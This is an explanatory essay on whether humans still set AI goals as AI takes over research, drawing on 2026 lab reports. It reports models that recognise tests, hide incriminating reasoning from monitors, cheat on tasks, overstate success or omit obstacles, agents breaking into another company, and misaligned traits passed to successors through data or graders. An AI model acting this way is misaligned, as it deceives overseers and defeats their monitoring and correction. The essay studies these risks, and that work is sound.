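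OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such findings in detail, thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

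Anthropic has also had such problems. Chan and colleagues cite its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as part of their evidence that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They also list reports from that summer in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each described incidents during their own cybersecurity tests.

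### Whether the tests can be trusted

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better record, OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

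That check is useful, but it can only catch suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to put anything incriminating there. The monitor relied on that reasoning to identify misbehaviour in the replayed tasks, so it might have flagged Astra less often even if Astra had behaved exactly as Sol did but written less about it. The planted-flag result is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI checked whether the model attacked something.

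The improvement from Sol to Astra is probably real, because it appears in many different tests, including several that OpenAI built after Astra's training had finished, but its size is much less certain. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is making such comparisons harder to interpret.

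### Caused by training, but not aimed at its purpose

Defenders of the specification argument can correctly reply that all this behaviour still comes from data and rewards that people chose. A finished model's parameters are their random starting values plus the small corrections that the training signal produced.

Training can cause an agent to run past coins just as it can cause one to look for them. Coins were the CoinRun agent's only reward for running to the right. That reward caused its behaviour, yet the agent was not aiming for the coins. Training causes almost everything a trained system does in this sense, so showing that training caused a behaviour cannot settle whether the system has the goal its makers intended.

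The defenders have a better reply. They can argue that people do influence a system's goals, because they keep finding these faults and reducing them by changing the data and rewards. Moving the coins changed what the agent went after. Penalising cheating in some tasks seems to have made Astra less likely to cheat in others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the improvements behind Astra ranged from its initial training data to the grading in its reinforcement learning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks to secure the systems it used and strengthen its alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

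This reply shows that people can correct a goal once they know it is wrong. The experimenters could see the agent run past the coin, and OpenAI could see GPT-6.1 Astra failing its tests. Sometimes people find out later, as when OpenAI strengthened its training after its agents had already broken into another company. Wiener worried about this order of events. The correction may also teach a model to hide the fault, as *Conditional misalignment* warns, and its makers would then lose their evidence that anything is wrong.

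Defenders can also point out that AI systems usually do what people ask. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received a serious flag in only 0.06% of tasks, but a minor one, for faults such as overstating its success, in 13.62%. Written rules about when to ask for approval also cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in office work by more than half.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how much work AI does. Astra's rate of serious flags is about one in 1,600 tasks. A person who gives it ten tasks a day might go months without seeing one, whereas a company running a million tasks a day would see more than 600 a day. If some of those tasks involved building the next AI system, the effects might also outlast the task.

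A system that had learned a slightly wrong goal would also behave well in everyday use. The CoinRun agent collected its coin in level after level, and its behaviour would have looked correct if researchers had never moved the coin. Everyday behaviour is good evidence of how a system will handle similar work, but much weaker evidence of how it will act when the intended goal and a similar one lead to different actions. An intelligence explosion would probably produce many such situations faster than anyone could test for them.

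## Who sets the objective when AI does the research

The specification argument assumes that every advance in AI needs a new goal from a person, so an intelligence explosion could go no faster than people could think of goals. That assumption was hard to test while people did nearly all AI research, but by August 2026 Anthropic rated AI as leading 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), this means AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Someone still has to write the prompt, so it matters how much the prompt leaves open.

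### Six choices that set the direction

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, grouped under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Most of these tasks follow a direction somebody has already chosen. Six choices do the most to set that direction, and the table shows roughly how people and AI shared these choices at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

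| Choice | What people do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Set it, as when OpenAI planned an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Nothing that either company reports |
| Research question | Choose which problems to work on | Proposes hypotheses and next steps within a chosen problem |
| Training data | Choose the sources and the kinds of task | Probably writes and selects some of the examples |
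| Reward or grader | Write the tests, scoring rules and principles | Applies them, often without a person checking each verdict |
| Evaluation | Decide which results to trust | Marks work and reviews code |
| Release | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy | Nothing that either company reports |

The entry on training data comes from Genewein and colleagues, who consider it plausible that AI already curates or creates data for the next generation of models. The rest comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for each day they worked themselves, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is a poor measure of influence, because a decision about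 what to work on may take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. The intervention rate is better evidence that people still direct the work: they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the division of work between people and AI to the stages of a career. A new employee gets a task such as repairing an export button, a more experienced one finds out why a network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. The company's model, Claude, can now do much of the first two kinds of work, so people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

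Anthropic has some early evidence that AI models are getting better at deciding what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each one what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The results also depend on an AI's judgement of which suggestion was better.

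Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff.

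Many researchers expect people's share of these choices to shrink. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to speed up programming first and then gradually work more independently. The paper divides this path into three stages: AI speeds up people's work, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. The work OpenAI and Anthropic describe is closest to the middle stage. One professor predicted that in the last stage people would be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

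The interviews show how some well-informed people think, but they are not a survey of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of them because they had already worked on self-improving AI, and only 25 agreed. Of those 25, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

### What people fixed and what the machine chose

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on an objective that people have written out in full. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new version. Language models propose the changes. When the goal is a faster way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the evaluator can check that a method always gives the right answer and count the multiplications it needs. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices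 of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation that Google uses to train its Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%. Gemini models proposed the changes, so this was a small case of recursive self-improvement. A person had decided exactly what counted as an improvement, and the system worked out which lines of code to change.

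Absolute Zero, a training method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has the model set its own practice problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others. It might predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples. It earns a reward for solving problems and another for setting them. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having set that problem is

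1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. As the model improves, problems that were hard become easy and stop earning a reward, so it has to set harder ones, without anyone writing new exercises or raising the standard.

Zhao and colleagues reported that their models did better on average at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. People had still chosen the kinds of problem, the reward formula and the original model, which had learned from human text. The formula also rewards difficulty whether or not a problem is worth solving. While setting a problem, one version of the model wrote that it aimed to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. Nobody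 had specified that aim, though the model may only have picked up the phrase from its training text.

AI had more freedom in a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which resembles the problem people would have in supervising AI more capable than themselves. Anthropic gave it to a group of Claude agents and scored them by

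share of the gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor performs alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would close three quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

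People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. The result is impressive, but the comparison favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The agents did extremely well on the score, which measured success in a small experiment, but less well at producing what the company presumably wanted, a method it could use.

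AI can also do the grading. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model then compares pairs of answers against a principle, a job that people do in ordinary post-training. In the original version, people still judged helpfulness. The principles are short, and applying them takes a lot of judgement. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and one answer gives the figure while the other refuses. The grader has to pick the less harmful answer, though the person asking could be a worried parent or someone planning an overdose. A person chose the word "harmful", but the grader's many thousands of verdicts largely determine what it means in training.

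### How long one goal lasts

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not measure the speed-up of real training. Still, they show that one instruction can remain useful through a year of large advances.

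Other criteria have become too easy. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can repair real software, scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, they rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in only fifteen months. Someone then has to write a harder test. If a year's progress took five weeks, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a test like CORE-Bench would last about six weeks. People might then struggle to write tests quickly enough, and companies would have a strong reason to let AI write them.

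AI cannot rely only on its own opinion of its work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review attempts to make models improve themselves and find that most soon stop making progress. When a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains end after a few rounds, and without outside information about what is correct, its revisions often make its reasoning worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people made. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so any self-improving system must use narrower tests.

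This is the best support for the claim about pace, because it shows that improvement needs a source of correction outside the model. But that source can be a computer running the programs, as in Absolute Zero, rather than a person. Another system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but in stages, so that the target isn't constantly moving. So the claim that each advance needs people to specify a new objective is wrong for work that a computer can check. It is more plausible where someone has to judge whether a result is useful or wise. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that companies automate, partly because it has many clear measures of success.

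People may limit the pace in other ways. Anthropic says its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. To help with review, the company has Claude check every proposed change too. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, leaving the rest for someone else to find.

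Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if AI never learned to choose problems well. If choosing problems takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI takes over the other 95%, the researcher can direct 20 times as many projects, provided there is enough computing power to run them. A person would still choose every problem, though people might eventually run out of time or good ideas.

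### What "better" leaves open

Even if a person still sets the overall aim, that aim may not govern everything below it. LeCun's comparison with a PhD supervisor assumes that it does. But an aim as short as "build a better model" could leave nearly all the specification to the machine.

Suppose a company gives its AI that instruction. Its present model scores 70 for programming and 55 for reporting its own mistakes. The AI produces two candidates:

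| Model | Programming | Reporting its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 70 | 55 |
| Candidate A | 90 | 60 |
| Candidate B | 80 | 85 |

Both candidates are better than the present model on both measures, so either would satisfy the instruction. To choose between them, the AI has to decide how much each measure counts. If programming has weight w and reporting has the rest, A wins when

90w + 60(1 − w) > 80w + 85(1 − w)

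which is true when w is more than about 0.71. If the AI gives programming three quarters of the weight, the company gets A, and if it gives programming two thirds, the company gets B. The person who wrote the instruction may not know that anyone made this choice. Nor does the instruction settle which abilities to measure in the first place.

The top-level aim rules some things out, since a model that was worse at everything would plainly fail. But it governs the lower-level choices only if people check them, or if the AI makes them as people would have wanted. Field and colleagues quote a declaration from Beijing that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. Someone could satisfy that rule by approving a plan to build a better model without ever seeing the weights.

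The second conclusion goes too far in the other direction, because people influence how the AI fills in the details. They chose much of its training text and wrote many of the principles and tests it learned from. An experienced cook told to "make something nice for dinner" decides nearly everything about the meal, and the guests may be happy with it. Leaving details to AI is similarly harmless when it understands what people want and aims at it. But delegation makes a mismatch between the learned and intended goals more serious, because the AI uses its learned goal to settle everything the instruction left open.

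People can also overrule the AI, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra model because of signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction greatly reduced the work it covered but hardly slowed this kind of training as a whole. OpenAI takes this as a sign that when a new restriction blocks one use of computing power, researchers will find others.

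### How errors could pass to successors

An AI that helps build its successor can influence it through the training data, the grader or the code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in an article Fortune carried that people have used older models to help build newer ones for years. Until now, people have made most of the important decisions between one model and the next. Chan and colleagues warn that with too little oversight, a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. An AI can also pass on an error without intending sabotage.

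In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models. The same method also passed on misaligned behaviour, and a person reading the numbers would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

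Models can also lose information from one generation to the next. When each model trains largely on text written by earlier ones, rare kinds of text gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease. A random sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of leaving the disease out. A model trained only on that sample would have no information about the disease, and neither would its successors unless someone added outside text. Developers can prevent much of this by continuing to add human writing, so the danger is greater in a closed loop, where no outside text is added, than in ordinary training.

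A grader can pass on a bias too. In an example with invented numbers, three models are built in turn, and each writes the grader for the next. The grader compares pairs of equally accurate reports, one that sounds confident and one that sounds cautious. A fair grader would pick the confident report half the time, but the first model's grader picks it 52% of the time.

| What happens to the bias | First model's grader | Second model's grader | Third model's grader |
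|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles each time | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| It stays the same | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| It doubles each time, but people remove three quarters of it before using each grader | 52% | 51% | 50.5% |

The bias could double because training repeats a small preference over thousands of comparisons. The second model learns to sound more confident than the first, then uses its own answers as examples of good work when it writes a grader. The bias might stay the same if the second model mostly copied the old grader. The last row gives figures for each model-written grader before people corrected it.

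If b is the number of percentage points above 50, m is how much the bias multiplies between graders, and c is the share of it that people remove, then

next b = m(1 − c)b

The bias shrinks if m(1 − c) is below 1, where m is the factor by which the bias multiplies each time and c is the share people remove. If it doubles each time, people have to remove more than half of it. If each model also added one point of new bias, removing three quarters would only keep the graders at 52%, because one of the old two points would remain and the new point would replace the other. A check by another AI with the same bias would remove nothing, because a grader that prefers confident reports would not see that preference as a fault in another grader.

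Small biases are also the hardest to find. In more than a third of 100-pair tests, even a fair grader would pick the confident report at least 52 times. People would need about 2,500 pairs to tell the first grader's 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence, but only about 160 to detect the third grader's 58%. At five minutes a pair, one person would take about five weeks to check 2,500. In the explosion Chan and colleagues describe, a year's worth of progress would happen in that time. A company could divide the work among more people if it still employed people who could tell a good report from one that merely sounds confident. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research themselves, they could lose the expertise they need to find such faults.
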